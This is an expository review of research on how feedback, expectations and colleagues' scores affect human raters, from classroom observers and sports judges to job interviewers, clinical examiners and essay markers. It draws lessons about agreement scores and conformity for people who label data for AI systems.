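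Both kinds of training produced the same average agreement, 66%, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior, and varied less in their counts, than the pairs who had trained themselves. The agreement scores alone would not have revealed these differences. Wildman had no criterion coding, so it isn't known which group applied the O'Leary code more as its designers intended.

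Wildman also quotes a 1973 warning by O'Leary and Kent that groups of observers can differ enough to distort the measured effect of a treatment if each group watches a different condition. The differences changed over time, so the researchers could not apply a fixed correction to each group. Two teams of labelers that develop different habits could similarly distort a comparison between two AI systems if each team rated a different system.

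Kent and colleagues (1977), in *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, tested three sources of inflated agreement together. Three groups of four observers coded classroom videotapes over 22 days. Agreement rose considerably when observers knew when the check would come and who would make it. It also rose when the researchers compared observers within a group instead of across groups, as it had in Wildman's pairs, and when no experimenter or monitor was in the room to prevent cheating. Unsupervised partners can apparently raise their agreement by comparing or correcting their sheets, without judging the child any better or predicting how the checker would score.

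Neither of these experiments tested what happens when partners are told how well they match. DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman did, in *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* (1977). Their observers worked in pairs, and the pairs received one of three kinds of feedback. For every pair, the researchers measured agreement between the partners and agreement with a criterion coding. The scores changed as follows:

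| What the pair was told | Agreement with partner | Agreement with criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Their agreement with each other and with the criterion | Rose | Rose |
| Only their agreement with each other | Rose | Fell |
| Nothing | Fell | Fell |

Pairs who saw only their agreement with each other seemed to be improving, but their records moved away from the criterion. In all three conditions, partners also agreed more with each other than with people in other pairs, which fits Wildman's finding that each pair develops its own interpretation.

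The pairs who were told nothing also moved away from the criterion, so the second row alone doesn't show that seeing a partner score makes people less accurate. The feedback may only have failed to stop a decline that would have happened anyway, while the rising score hid it. To show that the feedback made things worse, the decline would have to be steeper in the second row than in the third, and the published summary gives only the directions. Either way, anyone who relies on the score faces much the same practical problem, because it rises while the records get worse.

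The rising score in the first row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the criterion was one of the reference answers those pairs were learning to match. The increase could mean that they understood the code better, or that they had learned the habits of whoever wrote the criterion. The criterion was an outside standard for the pairs who saw only their agreement with each other, since nobody had scored them against it. The experiment also can't show whether the partner score contributed anything, because no pair received criterion feedback alone.

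For labelers, the experiment is a reason to distrust an agreement score that uses only a colleague's or a majority's answers.

### What the experimenter hoped to see

Feedback can also reward a particular result. O'Leary, Kent and Kanowitz (1975), in *Shaping Data Collection Congruent with Experimental Hypotheses*, had four observers record four kinds of disruptive behavior from two sets of classroom videotapes. One set was labeled "baseline" and the other "treatment", but each kind of behavior was equally frequent in both. The experimenter told the observers to expect two of the behaviors to decrease with treatment and the other two to stay the same. As the observers coded the treatment tapes, the experimenter responded positively to reports of the expected decreases and negatively to some unwelcome reports.

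The observers recorded the two target behaviors less often on the treatment tapes, but their records of the other two did not change. Since the tapes were matched, the decrease was an error. General tiredness or carelessness would probably have affected all four behaviors. But the experiment combined an expectation with approval, so it can't show how much error either would cause alone. It also had only four observers.

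Expectations seem to have less effect without that kind of approval. In *Field evaluation of observer bias under covert and overt monitoring* (1973), Skindrud studied seven women who observed families at home. Five knew which families were in therapy and at what stage, and two did not. Skindrud found no sign of a large bias toward the expected differences. When the women knew they were being checked, the informed observers recorded more deviant behavior than the others, but they did so for every type of family, in treatment or not. Skindrud thought knowing about the study might have made them more alert to such behavior. Because only two women were uninformed, the difference may just reflect differences between the individual observers.

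Wildman's 1977 dissertation describes how such shifts can happen without any change in what observers can see. It uses signal detection theory's distinction between sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from background noise, and bias, the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a signal. Sensitivity tends to be stable, but a sentence of instruction can change bias. Wildman showed untrained students pictures of a girl, sorted the students by how readily they reported the target behavior, and then asked some to judge more leniently or more strictly. When lenient students were told to be stricter and strict students to be more lenient, their totals became more alike, but the number of pictures on which they agreed did not change.

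Two judges' totals can converge without the judges agreeing on more pictures. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, a lenient judge marks 40 and a strict judge marks 20, all of which the lenient judge also marked. They agree on 80 pictures, 20 that both marked and 60 that neither did. After new instructions, each marks 30, but they have only 20 in common, so they still agree on 80 pictures. A manager who compares labelers by how often they flag a violation would see the disagreement disappear, even though the labelers agree on no more pictures than before.

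Money can also shift an observer's threshold for recording a behavior. In a later experiment by Lerman and colleagues (2010), adults scored behavior in short video clips, and feedback and rewards led them to count too much or too little. Clearer definitions reduced the distortion only slightly. A longer labeling guideline may therefore do little to prevent bias if labelers are paid to favor one label.

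### What the researchers advised

O'Leary and colleagues recommended that experimenters avoid giving observers feedback that depends on the results they report. This is easy when the feedback concerns the outcome of a treatment but harder when it is meant to teach the coding rules, because telling an observer that she missed a yawn also tells her that the trainer wants more yawns.

Taplin and Reid noticed that agreement fell abruptly and then stayed fairly level, and suggested training observers well past the required standard so that they would still meet it after the drop. If observers lose 16 points when training ends and the study needs 70%, they would have to reach 86% first. Taplin and Reid also proposed judging trainees by a measure that accounts for the complexity of their material, since someone who reaches 70% with a quiet family may not do so with a lively one. Both proposals would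 help with inattention and poor preparation, but neither would stop observers from adjusting to a particular assessor.

A later study with far more training found no drop from overt to covert checks. *Coding of interactions* followed eight people through a 150-hour program in coding young children's interactions, after which they met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases and hear how they were performing. The drops in the earlier experiments are therefore avoidable, at least for a small and closely supervised team. But the study changed the training, equipment and supervision together, so it can't show which mattered. A covert check would also miss any drift that all eight shared.

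Wildman advised observers to take questions about the code to one trainer and not to each other. This should stop pairs from developing their own standards, and the trained pairs in the 1974 experiment produced steadier counts. But a trainer who misreads the definition of vocalization will pass the mistake on to every observer, and they will still agree closely with the trainer and one another.

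## Sports judges, interviewers and clinical examiners shown colleagues' scores

Gymnastics judges, job interviewers and the doctors who examine medical students are more experienced than the student observers of the 1970s, and their ratings help decide who wins, who gets hired and who passes. They usually have no answer key from experts, so any feedback they get compares their ratings only with their colleagues', much like a labeler whose score comes from the majority answer. None of them labeled data for AI, but two of the studies followed raters at their real jobs, one for more than four years.

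### Marks shown after every routine

In some sports, judges on a panel get open feedback, which means they learn each other's marks for one performance before marking the next. Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) tested whether this makes judges conform in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*. Boen's group published a similar experiment with gymnastics judges in 2008.

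In the gymnastics experiment, the researchers randomly divided 23 certified Flemish judges into panels of at most five. Every panel scored the same 30 filmed vaults, 15 in each of two phases. The researchers gave or withheld feedback separately in each phase, so a panel could have it in both phases, only the first, only the second, or neither.

In the first phase, marks varied less within panels with feedback than within panels without it. In the second phase, the effect of the earlier feedback continued even where the researchers had switched the feedback off. Mercier and Heiniger (2018) list this conformity among the known biases in gymnastics in *Judging the Judges*, a statistical study of international gymnastics judging.

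Judges received feedback after marking each vault, so it could affect only their later marks, just as most labelers' agreement scores can affect only their later labels. A judge might learn, for example, that the others deduct less for a step on landing.

### After the feedback stopped

The researchers concluded that the influence on the gymnastics judges was informational, meaning that the judges were unsure of the correct marks and took their colleagues' marks as evidence. They reasoned that a judge who only feared standing out could have gone back to her own standard once her colleagues no longer saw her marks, but the judges kept conforming.

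That reading is sensible, but the result supports it only moderately. The experimenters still collected every mark, so colleagues were not the judges' only audience. A judge may also have moved toward the panel to avoid embarrassment and then stayed there out of fairness, to hold the sixteenth gymnast to the same standard as the fifteenth. Fifteen vaults is also a short test of whether an opinion has changed, since the shift in laboratory subjects' face ratings lasted three days but was gone after a week.

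The small number of panels is another weakness. The 23 judges sat in panels of at most five, so there were at least five panels, divided among four sequences of feedback. Unless the panels were very small, some sequences had only one or two panels. Judges on a panel with feedback influence one another, so they don't count as independent cases, and a single panel whose judges agreed unusually closely could make a temporary effect look lasting.

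The rope-skipping experiment used the same design with 27 certified judges of difficulty. Feedback again made the scores within a panel more alike, but in the second phase the conformity disappeared once the feedback stopped. Boen and colleagues therefore attributed the conformity to normative influence. They contrasted the result with earlier research on synchronized swimming, where the conformity had lasted.

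Gymnastics judges may learn from their colleagues, while rope-skipping judges only defer to them. Alternatively, rope-skipping judges may have believed their panel but needed constant reminders. A judge who has learned that the panel is a little more generous might forget how much more after a few routines without feedback, and drift back. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one experiment in each sport, with few panels.

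Researchers still suspect that gymnastics judges conform partly for normative reasons. *Calibration and Conformity Bias in Gymnastics Judging*, a doctoral project that began in 2021, is based on the hypothesis that better calibration before a competition and changes in how judges are evaluated could reduce conformity. If that is right, judges conform partly because of how officials evaluate them, and hiding their colleagues' marks would remove only some of the pressure.

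### Seeing the referee's score first

In judo, a head referee announced a score, and two corner referees of lower status had to correct it in public if they disagreed. *Corner referees in judo conform to the head referee* (2012) reports an experiment in which 20 certified Flemish referees scored two sets of 11 ambiguous video clips from referee training, one set with the head referee's score in view and one without. The referees departed from the head referee's score at least 10% less often when they could see it.

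The referees conformed on individual clips. They knew the head referee's score before they gave their own, and this changed some of their scores. Their reasons are less clear. A senior colleague's opinion is evidence about an ambiguous clip, so deferring to it may be sensible, and it may also be professionally prudent. The reported comparison counts disagreements with the head referee, not mistakes, so it doesn't show whether deference made the scoring worse.

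If a corner referee agrees because the head referee has already given a score, the second score adds little information, whatever the motive for agreeing. The researchers suggested giving each referee an electronic device for entering a score without seeing the head referee's. A labeling team could likewise hide the first label until the second labeler has submitted one.

Judges usually learn something about their colleagues' scores anyway. León-Prados and Ramos note in *Daily Evaluation for Acrobatic Gymnastics Judges* that the only feedback acrobatic gymnastics judges get during a competition is the final trimmed mean on the scoreboard, which excludes the extreme marks. A judge who gave 8.2 and sees 8.7 can infer that colleagues generally scored higher. American college gymnastics requires judges to score independently, but when their scores differ widely, the chief judge calls them together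 to find out why, according to College Gym News' *Judge's Inquiry* (2022). The conference may reveal that a judge missed a fall, but it also means that a judge with an unusual score can expect to defend it in front of colleagues and a crowd.

Lee reported in 2008 that figure-skating judges have an "outlier aversion bias", meaning that they avoid marks far from the mean of the other judges. Marks given in competition have real stakes, unlike marks given to filmed vaults. But judges who watch the same skater should give similar marks anyway, and competition records don't contain the marks each judge would have given alone, so the size of the bias is harder to establish than in an experiment.

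### When the panel is the answer key

The international gymnastics federation has good reason to monitor its judges, because some are biased and a few may cheat. Its Judge Evaluation Program sends them feedback and helps select judges for events such as the Olympic Games. Mercier and Heiniger designed its current statistics, using marks from 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016.

In principle, each routine has a correct execution score, since the rules define the deductions. In practice nobody knows it for certain. The federation reviews some routines on video afterward, but not all, and reviewers who know the original marks may be influenced by them. Mercier and Heiniger therefore used the median of all the available marks as a stand-in for the true score. For each routine, they calculate:

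marking score = (judge's mark − median mark) / typical judging error at that level of performance

They divide by the typical error because judges agree much more closely about excellent routines than about poor ones. An error of 0.3 is worse for a vault that deserves 9.6 than for a parallel bars routine that deserves 5.0. They calculate a judge's overall score by squaring the marking scores, averaging them and taking the square root. A perfect judge would score 0, and an ordinary one scores about 1.

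Suppose five judges give a routine 8.8, 8.9, 8.9, 9.0 and 8.5, and the typical error is 0.2. The median is 8.9, so the fifth judge's marking score is −2, by far the worst on the panel. But if she saw a bent knee that the others missed, she was the only one who was right. Mercier and Heiniger warn that an outlying mark may come from a judge whose colleagues are all wrong. The gymnast's result would also exclude the 8.5, because a panel of five normally counts only the middle three marks.

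The program also flags suspicious marks, and it is stricter with judges who have been accurate in the past. It flags a mark when the gap from the median exceeds twice the typical error multiplied by the judge's overall score, but never when the gap is 0.1 or less. With a typical error of 0.2, a judge whose overall score is 0.5 is flagged for a gap above 0.2, while an erratic judge with a score of 1.5 is flagged only above 0.6. This makes sense for catching a skilled judge who cheats once, but it also means that judges who have stayed closest to the panel are flagged for smaller disagreements than other judges.

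The federation has a partial safeguard, because large disagreements within a panel lead to a careful video review, which could show that the judge who saw the bent knee was right. A labeling platform that compares its workers with the majority and never reexamines the items has no such safeguard.

Conformity among judges would also distort the measure itself, because Mercier and Heiniger recommend recalculating the typical error every four years from recent marks. If judges became more alike without becoming more accurate, the typical error would shrink, say from 0.2 to 0.1. A judge who was 0.2 from the median would then go from a marking score of 1 to 2 without marking any differently. In the federation's figures, judging would appear to have improved, and the judges who still differed from the median would look worse.

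Hand-picked experts don't obviously solve this. The federation also appoints "reference judges" with extra power over the result, but Mercier and Heiniger found them no better than ordinary panel judges. However, they measured both groups mainly by distance from the median mark. A reference judge who correctly noticed something most of the panel missed would have been rated less accurate, so the reference judges may still have been better in such cases.

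### Strictness and verdicts

A judge who learns that her marks are higher than everyone else's can respond in two ways. She can lower all her marks by the same amount, which changes her severity, meaning how strict or lenient she is on the whole. Or she can change her verdict on particular performances to match what she thinks the others will give. In this invented example, either response brings her average into line:

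| | Vault 1 | Vault 2 | Vault 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other judges' average mark | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Her own mark | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| After lowering every mark by 0.3 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| After matching the others each time | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

If the judge adjusts only her overall severity, she still ranks the third vault above the second, so the panel still benefits from her opinion. If she instead matches the other judges on every vault, she ranks the second above the third, as they do, and her marks add no information to theirs. Adjusting severity improves agreement less than matching does. It reduces her average distance from the other judges from 0.37 to 0.27, but increases her distance on the second vault from 0.1 to 0.4.

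Adjusting severity is usually the easier of the two changes to justify. When each candidate meets only one or two raters, the result can depend on getting a lenient one, which is unfair. The gymnastics federation holds that a judge who ranks everyone correctly but is always too strict is a bad judge, because the rules fix the size of each deduction. But a lenient rater may be the only one applying the scale properly, and moving toward the average would then make her less accurate.

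When labelers only choose the better of two responses, differences in their severity cancel out. A lenient labeler might rate two chatbot responses 6 and 5 out of 7, and a strict one might rate them 4 and 3, but both would choose the first. A labeler can therefore raise an agreement score only by changing some choices, not by becoming generally stricter. Severity does matter when labelers rate responses one at a time or decide whether each breaks a rule.

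The gymnastics judges' scores could have moved closer together because some judges became more generous overall, or because some learned that the panel cares little about bent knees and marked later vaults accordingly. The judo referees changed their verdicts on individual clips. In the next two studies, the feedback to interviewers and clinical examiners was mainly about how severely they scored.

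### A spreadsheet once a year

Hartwell and Campion (2016), in *Getting on the Same Page*, studied 118 interviewers who conducted more than 20,000 job interviews for a large organization over four and a half years. The interviewers were long-serving employees and recent retirees who had 12 hours of training every September. They asked all candidates the same questions and rated each answer from 1 to 7, using written examples of low, medium and high answers. Two interviewers saw each candidate.

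Once a year, managers emailed each interviewer a spreadsheet that listed every interviewer's average rating and the overall average. The spreadsheet identified interviewers by code number, and each interviewer knew only their own code. Managers could see which average belonged to each interviewer, but gave no bonuses or penalties based on it.

After the first report, ratings moved toward the overall average. Hartwell and Campion's model gives these changes for interviewers who had been one standard deviation above or below it:

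| | Before | After | Expected from regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient interviewers | 5.52 | 5.44 | 5.47 |
| Severe interviewers | 5.20 | 5.23 | 5.21 |

Both shifts are tiny for a seven-point scale. Regression to the mean probably accounts for 0.05 of the larger one, the lenient interviewers' 0.08-point drop. That leaves changes of 0.03 and 0.02 points that the reports may have caused.

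The standard deviation of the interviewers' averages fell from 0.18 before the first report to 0.12 after it, which makes a real effect more likely. Regression to the mean doesn't normally shrink the spread of a whole group, because as some people move back from the extremes, others move out to them. The comparison is imperfect, since the two periods had somewhat different interviewers, and averages based on more interviews vary less. There was also no control group of interviewers who didn't get the reports. But Hartwell and Campion found that most of each year's change came in the six months between the report and the September training, so the training is an unlikely cause.

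Lenient interviewers seem to have changed their scores more than severe ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. Hartwell and Campion suggest that lenient interviewers feel more accountable. If they let through a poor candidate, colleagues may have to work with that person, whereas nobody finds out how well a rejected candidate would have done. Labelers who screen for harmful content could face a similar imbalance if clients complain about missed violations but never notice harmless items flagged by mistake.

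Paired interviewers also agreed more closely. The average gap between their ratings of the same candidate fell from 0.22 to 0.19 points, and the correlation between their ratings rose from 0.85 to 0.89. The gap measures how similar their numbers were, while the correlation measures how similarly they ordered the candidates. An interviewer who lowered every rating equally would not change that order, so something besides a uniform shift must have contributed to the higher correlation.

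Part of the explanation may be that interviewers began to use more of the scale. The average variance of each interviewer's own ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.22. Wider differences between candidates raise the correlation between two interviewers even if the gap between their ratings stays the same. Interviewers who wanted to play safe would have rated everyone near the overall average, which would have reduced the variance. The increase is therefore fairly good evidence against the simplest kind of conformity, though it doesn't show that the interviewers' distinctions between candidates were correct.

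An annual average would not have helped an interviewer predict a partner's rating of a particular candidate. The organization also required partners to discuss any ratings that differed by two points or more, though they did not have to agree. The data contain only the ratings after discussion, so some of the recorded agreement came from these conversations, both before and after the reports began.

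The benefits did not keep growing. The first two rows below cover everyone who interviewed in a given period, and the last two cover only the interviewers who worked in all four periods.

| | Before any report | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.34 | 5.34 | 5.26 | 5.24 |
| Variance of an interviewer's own ratings | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
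| Gap between partners | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| Correlation between partners | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The gap between partners hardly changed after the second report, while the correlation peaked and then fell. By the last period, interviewers distinguished less between candidates than before the first report. Hartwell and Campion suggest that the reports lost their novelty, and that interviewers did not manage the variance of their scores because the reports did not include it. Only 24 interviewers worked in all four periods, so the late changes are uncertain.

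The average rating also fell. Lenient interviewers may have lowered their ratings more than severe ones raised theirs, and interviewers then see the lower average as the norm in the next year's report. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A recession that began during the study may instead have weakened the pool of candidates, but Hartwell and Campion think this unlikely because earlier stages of selection filtered applicants.

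### Who gets the job

Hartwell and Campion could not test whether the interviewers chose better employees, because the organization did not provide data on who was hired or how they performed. Instead, they simulated 100 interviewers and 9,576 interviews, with a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and later job performance. They gave each simulated interviewer a fixed amount of extra leniency or severity, typically about 0.06 points, to match the change after the first real report.

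The correlation with job performance stayed at 0.41. One interviewer's ratings of different candidates typically varied by nearly half a point, so an error of 0.06 rarely put a poor candidate ahead of a good one. When Hartwell and Campion tripled the error, to represent less structured interviews, the correlation fell to 0.39. Correcting for severity in three sets of real interviews also made little or no difference to the correlation.

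The errors did affect which individuals were hired. Without them, 9% of those hired would have been different people when the simulated employer hired the top 10% of candidates, and 4% when it hired half. Small differences matter most near the cutoff, so reducing severity errors can make selection fairer even if it barely improves the average quality of those selected.

The simulation leaves out the more worrying kind of conformity, in which interviewers abandon correct opinions about particular candidates to match their partners. It treats every difference in severity as an error and assumes that interviewers otherwise judge as they did before. If real interviewers also conformed in this way, agreement would rise and the correlation with job performance could fall. Testing that would require an outside criterion such as later job performance, which the employer could observe only for the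 people it hired.

### Sixteen examiners in Queensland

Clinical examiners got more detailed feedback, but it had less visible effect. In *On the same page*, Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017) studied 16 general practitioners who examined third-year medical students at the University of Queensland. Each student saw actors playing patients in two cases, one about diagnosis and one about management, and an examiner rated the student's performance from 1 (unsafe) to 7. In July 2013 the examiners received a summary of everybody's ratings over the previous 18 months, with code numbers in place of names. It showed each examiner's average, how far it was from every other examiner's, and the average for each case.

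Sturman and colleagues compared two rounds of examinations before the summary with two rounds after it, and found no significant effect once they allowed for the difficulty of the cases. A simpler analysis suggested that strict examiners had become 0.37 points more generous on the diagnostic case, but not on the management case. Lenient examiners did not become significantly stricter on either. The published confidence interval for the 0.37-point rise is 0.14 to 0.28, which excludes the estimate. At least one of those numbers must be a misprint, which is a reason not to rely on the result.

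The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only eight examiners worked both before and after the summary. The diagnostic ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so with 120 ratings before and 120 after, the standard error of a change in the average is roughly 0.12 points, even if every rating is treated as independent. The study could not have detected a shift as small as the interviewers'. Examiners also saw different students and different cases, so a high average might have come from an easy case or a strong group rather than from leniency.

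Examiners may also have had little stable severity to correct. An examiner's average rating in 2012 poorly predicted the same examiner's average in early 2013, with correlations of 0.42 for the diagnostic case and 0.18 for the management case. If severity changes that much on its own, a report on the last 18 months may describe habits the examiner no longer has, and an examiner who tried to compensate for them could overshoot.

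The examiners liked the feedback and wanted more of it, but seven of the 15 who answered the survey planned no changes. One wrote that they would need more information to know "if this makes our marking any more valid". Some accepted that the outliers, including themselves, might be right. Unlike many labelers, they faced no penalty for disagreeing.

Another examiner said that the summary supported hard decisions to fail students, because it showed that colleagues were prepared to fail them too. Sturman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that examiners sometimes pass a student they privately think should fail. Seeing colleagues' ratings may relieve the pressure on such an examiner to be lenient, and moving toward those ratings would also bring the examiner's mark closer to their own opinion.

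## Essay markers trained and monitored for agreement

Essay markers have working conditions closer to a labeler's than any of the other raters compared here. The board running a large exam may hire more than a thousand markers, train them on a written guideline, and compare a sample of their marks with reference answers. Markers who disagree too often can lose the job, a risk the clinical examiners in Queensland never faced. Exam boards also have essays that senior examiners have marked in advance, so they don't have to rely on the panel's median the way gymnastics does. As with the other trades, the results apply to labelers only by analogy.

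### How a large exam checks its markers

About 1.7 million American students took one English exam in spring 2017. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes how the markers worked:

1. They studied the rubric, which states what each score requires, and a set of benchmark answers that illustrated every score.
2. They scored practice answers and got feedback.
3. To qualify, they had to match the experts' scores on at least seven of ten answers in one of two test sets. A single score two points away from the experts' failed the set.
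4. Once they were marking for real, 5% of the answers they scored were ones that experts had already scored. Nothing distinguished these from the rest.
5. A second marker independently scored 15% of the answers.
6. Supervisors used the results of both checks to decide whose marking to audit.

The hidden answers work like gold questions. Exam managers may retrain markers who miss too many, have their work re-marked or end their contracts, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020).

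### A third marker and an "imaginary consensus"

On some exams, two people mark every piece of work, and a third person does too if their marks differ by more than one point. The third mark replaces whichever of the original marks is further from it. If two markers give an essay 2 and 5 on a six-point scale and the third gives it 4, the 4 and the 5 count, and the marker who gave the 2 has a discrepancy on record. Markers with too many discrepancies face retraining or dismissal.

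Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, argues that this rule pushes markers to conform to "an imaginary consensus". The consensus is imaginary because a marker working alone can't see the colleague's score and can only guess what a typical colleague would give.

To show what complete success would look like, Linacre made up a table in which ten judges rate seven pieces of work from 1 to 6 and never differ by more than a point on any of them. The ten rows contain only four patterns:

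| Judges with this pattern | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Linacre then fitted a Rasch model, which places the quality of the work, the severity of the judges and the boundaries between scores on one scale, measured in logits. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighboring scores by about 2.7. The model estimates the distance between scores from how often judges disagree. If judges often split between a 3 and a 5, those two scores can't represent very different levels of quality. In Linacre's table judges never split that way, so the model spreads the scores over about 40 logits. For comparison, the boundaries between the four grades of a German university-entrance exam spanned about six logits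 in one of the two datasets analyzed in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021).

The scale reaches 40 logits here only because the larger disagreements are missing. A scale that long would normally imply that judges can tell good work from bad with almost mechanical precision. Linacre argues that each mark should add independent information about the work. Two markers who always agree give no more information than one, so a rule that forces agreement can raise reliability statistics while making the marks less valid.

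Linacre wrote the ratings in the table to fit the rule, so they can't show that real markers conform. He notes that assessments with this procedure sometimes report scales of more than 30 logits, which is better evidence, but such scales can also arise without conformity. In the example of the 2 and the 5, both markers judged honestly, and the exam office removed their disagreement when it replaced the 2. Anyone who analyzed only the marks the office kept would find a gap of one point. A stretched scale therefore means that disagreement is missing from the data, and one would need the original marks to learn whether the markers suppressed it or the exam office deleted it.

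### What lost independence costs

Averaging several marks helps because the markers' errors partly cancel out. Errors that they share don't cancel. Suppose each marker's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two markers correlate at ρ. The error variance of the average of n marks is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent markers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent markers that the n correlated ones are worth:

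m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Markers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Ten markers whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 are about as informative as 2.7 independent markers. Hiring ninety more adds little, because the equivalent number of independent markers can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 here. Agreement between markers who both give high marks to good essays doesn't lower this number, because ρ measures only the correlation between their errors.

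The formula also holds the size of each marker's error fixed, whereas training is supposed to reduce it. Suppose training halves the error variance but raises the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.3. With two markers, the error variance of their average falls from 0.50 to 0.33 (in units of the original σ²). With ten markers, it rises from 0.10 to 0.19, so training makes the average less accurate. The break-even point lies between four and five markers. A good deal of conformity can therefore be acceptable in an exam that uses one or two markers per essay, if each marker's errors become smaller. It may not be acceptable in a project that averages ten labels per item.

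Analysts who overlook shared errors will also be too confident in their results. Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, a help page Linacre wrote for his rating software, gives a rough correction. In its example, markers agreed exactly on 29.5% of comparisons, while the model predicted 21.6% for independent markers. The correction multiplies every standard error by the square root of the ratio of observed to predicted agreement, which is about 1.17 in this example.

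It is harder to say how far markers share errors in practice. The best evidence comes from English A-levels, the exams that most applicants to English universities take. In *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) analyzed 5,500 checks on 567 markers from 2003. The markers had trained for a day in teams of about five, each with a supervisor. Each marker then scored five photocopied scripts for which the principal examiner had set the correct mark. Differences between teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation in how close the marks came to the correct ones, and differences between markers within a team accounted for 6%.

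Supervisors did not help set the correct marks for these scripts, so they could not have created the team differences by grading generously. Baird and colleagues concluded that the differences arose in the discussions at the training meetings, even though every team had discussed example scripts with the principal examiner's marks attached. Wildman's pairs of classroom observers had likewise developed their own readings of a shared code. The analysis covered the size of each error but not its direction, and two members of an inaccurate team might err in opposite directions, so the 16% is not an estimate of ρ.

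The supervisors also re-marked five ordinary scripts from each marker, and they could see the marker's score. On papers scored element by element, the typical gap between marker and supervisor was 1.0% of the maximum mark, compared with 1.4% between marker and principal examiner. On papers that called for one overall judgment, the gaps were 2.0% and 2.7%. Markers chose these scripts, which might explain part of the difference. But Baird and colleagues cite two experiments from the 1970s in which second markers agreed less with the first when the first mark was hidden, so the supervisors probably deferred to the marks they saw, much as the judo referees did.

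Within teams, markers' accuracy under one check correlated at 0.60 with their accuracy under the other, so the two checks did not always pick out the same people. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, because each check covered only about five scripts, but whether a marker near the threshold for dismissal kept the job might well have depended on which check was used.

### What happens when markers see how they compare

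Feedback to markers often concerns severity, and it has had some success in making markers more alike in this respect. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no marking experience to get individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups ended up with smaller differences in severity than the control group. Those who had feedback twice also showed less misfit than those who had it once, meaning their scores were closer to a Rasch model's predictions. The improvement in severity lasted in the group that had feedback twice.

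Random assignment makes it likely that the feedback caused the change. But less misfit does not necessarily mean better marking, because the model's predictions come from the markers' own scores. A marker can reduce misfit by judging more carefully or by giving scores closer to everyone else's.

*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) describes an earlier attempt to test feedback during a real exam, California's Golden State Examination. The researchers estimated markers' severity over five successive periods and gave feedback to the table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to their markers. Severity drifted toward the mean, as one would expect if markers were conforming. But the planned comparison with markers who got no feedback failed, which Hoskens and Wilson blamed on contamination among the table leaders. Presumably leaders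 who had seen the feedback changed how they supervised everyone. Without that comparison, the drift could have come from the feedback, from talk at the tables, or from regression to the mean.

Feedback can also leave markers further apart in severity. Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, trained 11 Swedish primary teachers who grade a national speaking test. The teachers learned how their grades compared with the group's and with official benchmarks, and were labeled "hawks" (strict), "doves" (lenient) or "blackbirds" (close to the benchmark). They then graded recordings alone and discussed the results in small groups. Afterward they ranked the students more consistently, but differed more in severity. Hawks may have overcorrected after learning their label, but with 11 teachers and no control group, the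 increase could equally be chance.

Markers also differ in how they respond. Sundqvist and colleagues report that Elder and colleagues found positive outcomes in 2005 when they tested whether individual feedback improves training. The same researchers were more cautious about an online program for markers of university students' writing, finding "considerable individual variation in receptiveness" (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007, *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*). In *Re-training writing raters online*, the changes in consistency were small, with the online group perhaps slightly more consistent afterward and the face-to-face group slightly more variable.

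Two larger tests measured accuracy, with different results. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments at ETS, the American organization that runs the TOEFL and GRE exams. Newly trained markers got immediate feedback on about a quarter of the answers they scored, and a control group got none. The feedback gave the correct score along with either a written explanation or a form that listed the answer's strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds of feedback made markers more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the explanation.

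In *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, 181 student teachers and 114 experienced teachers each scored ten newspaper articles written by German eighth-graders. They gave each article an overall score and separate scores for content, style and mechanics. One group saw a bar chart after each of the first five articles, with their own scores next to the experts'. Another group saw a single chart of their averages after the fifth article, and a third group saw no chart.

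Teachers who had seen a chart rated the task about 0.3 points more interesting on a six-point scale than the others did, but they were no more accurate on the last five texts. On the overall score, those who had seen five charts matched the experts slightly less often than the other two groups, though the researchers advise against reading much into one result among many. Teachers in all three groups were still clearly too strict about style, an error that a chart of averages should reveal.

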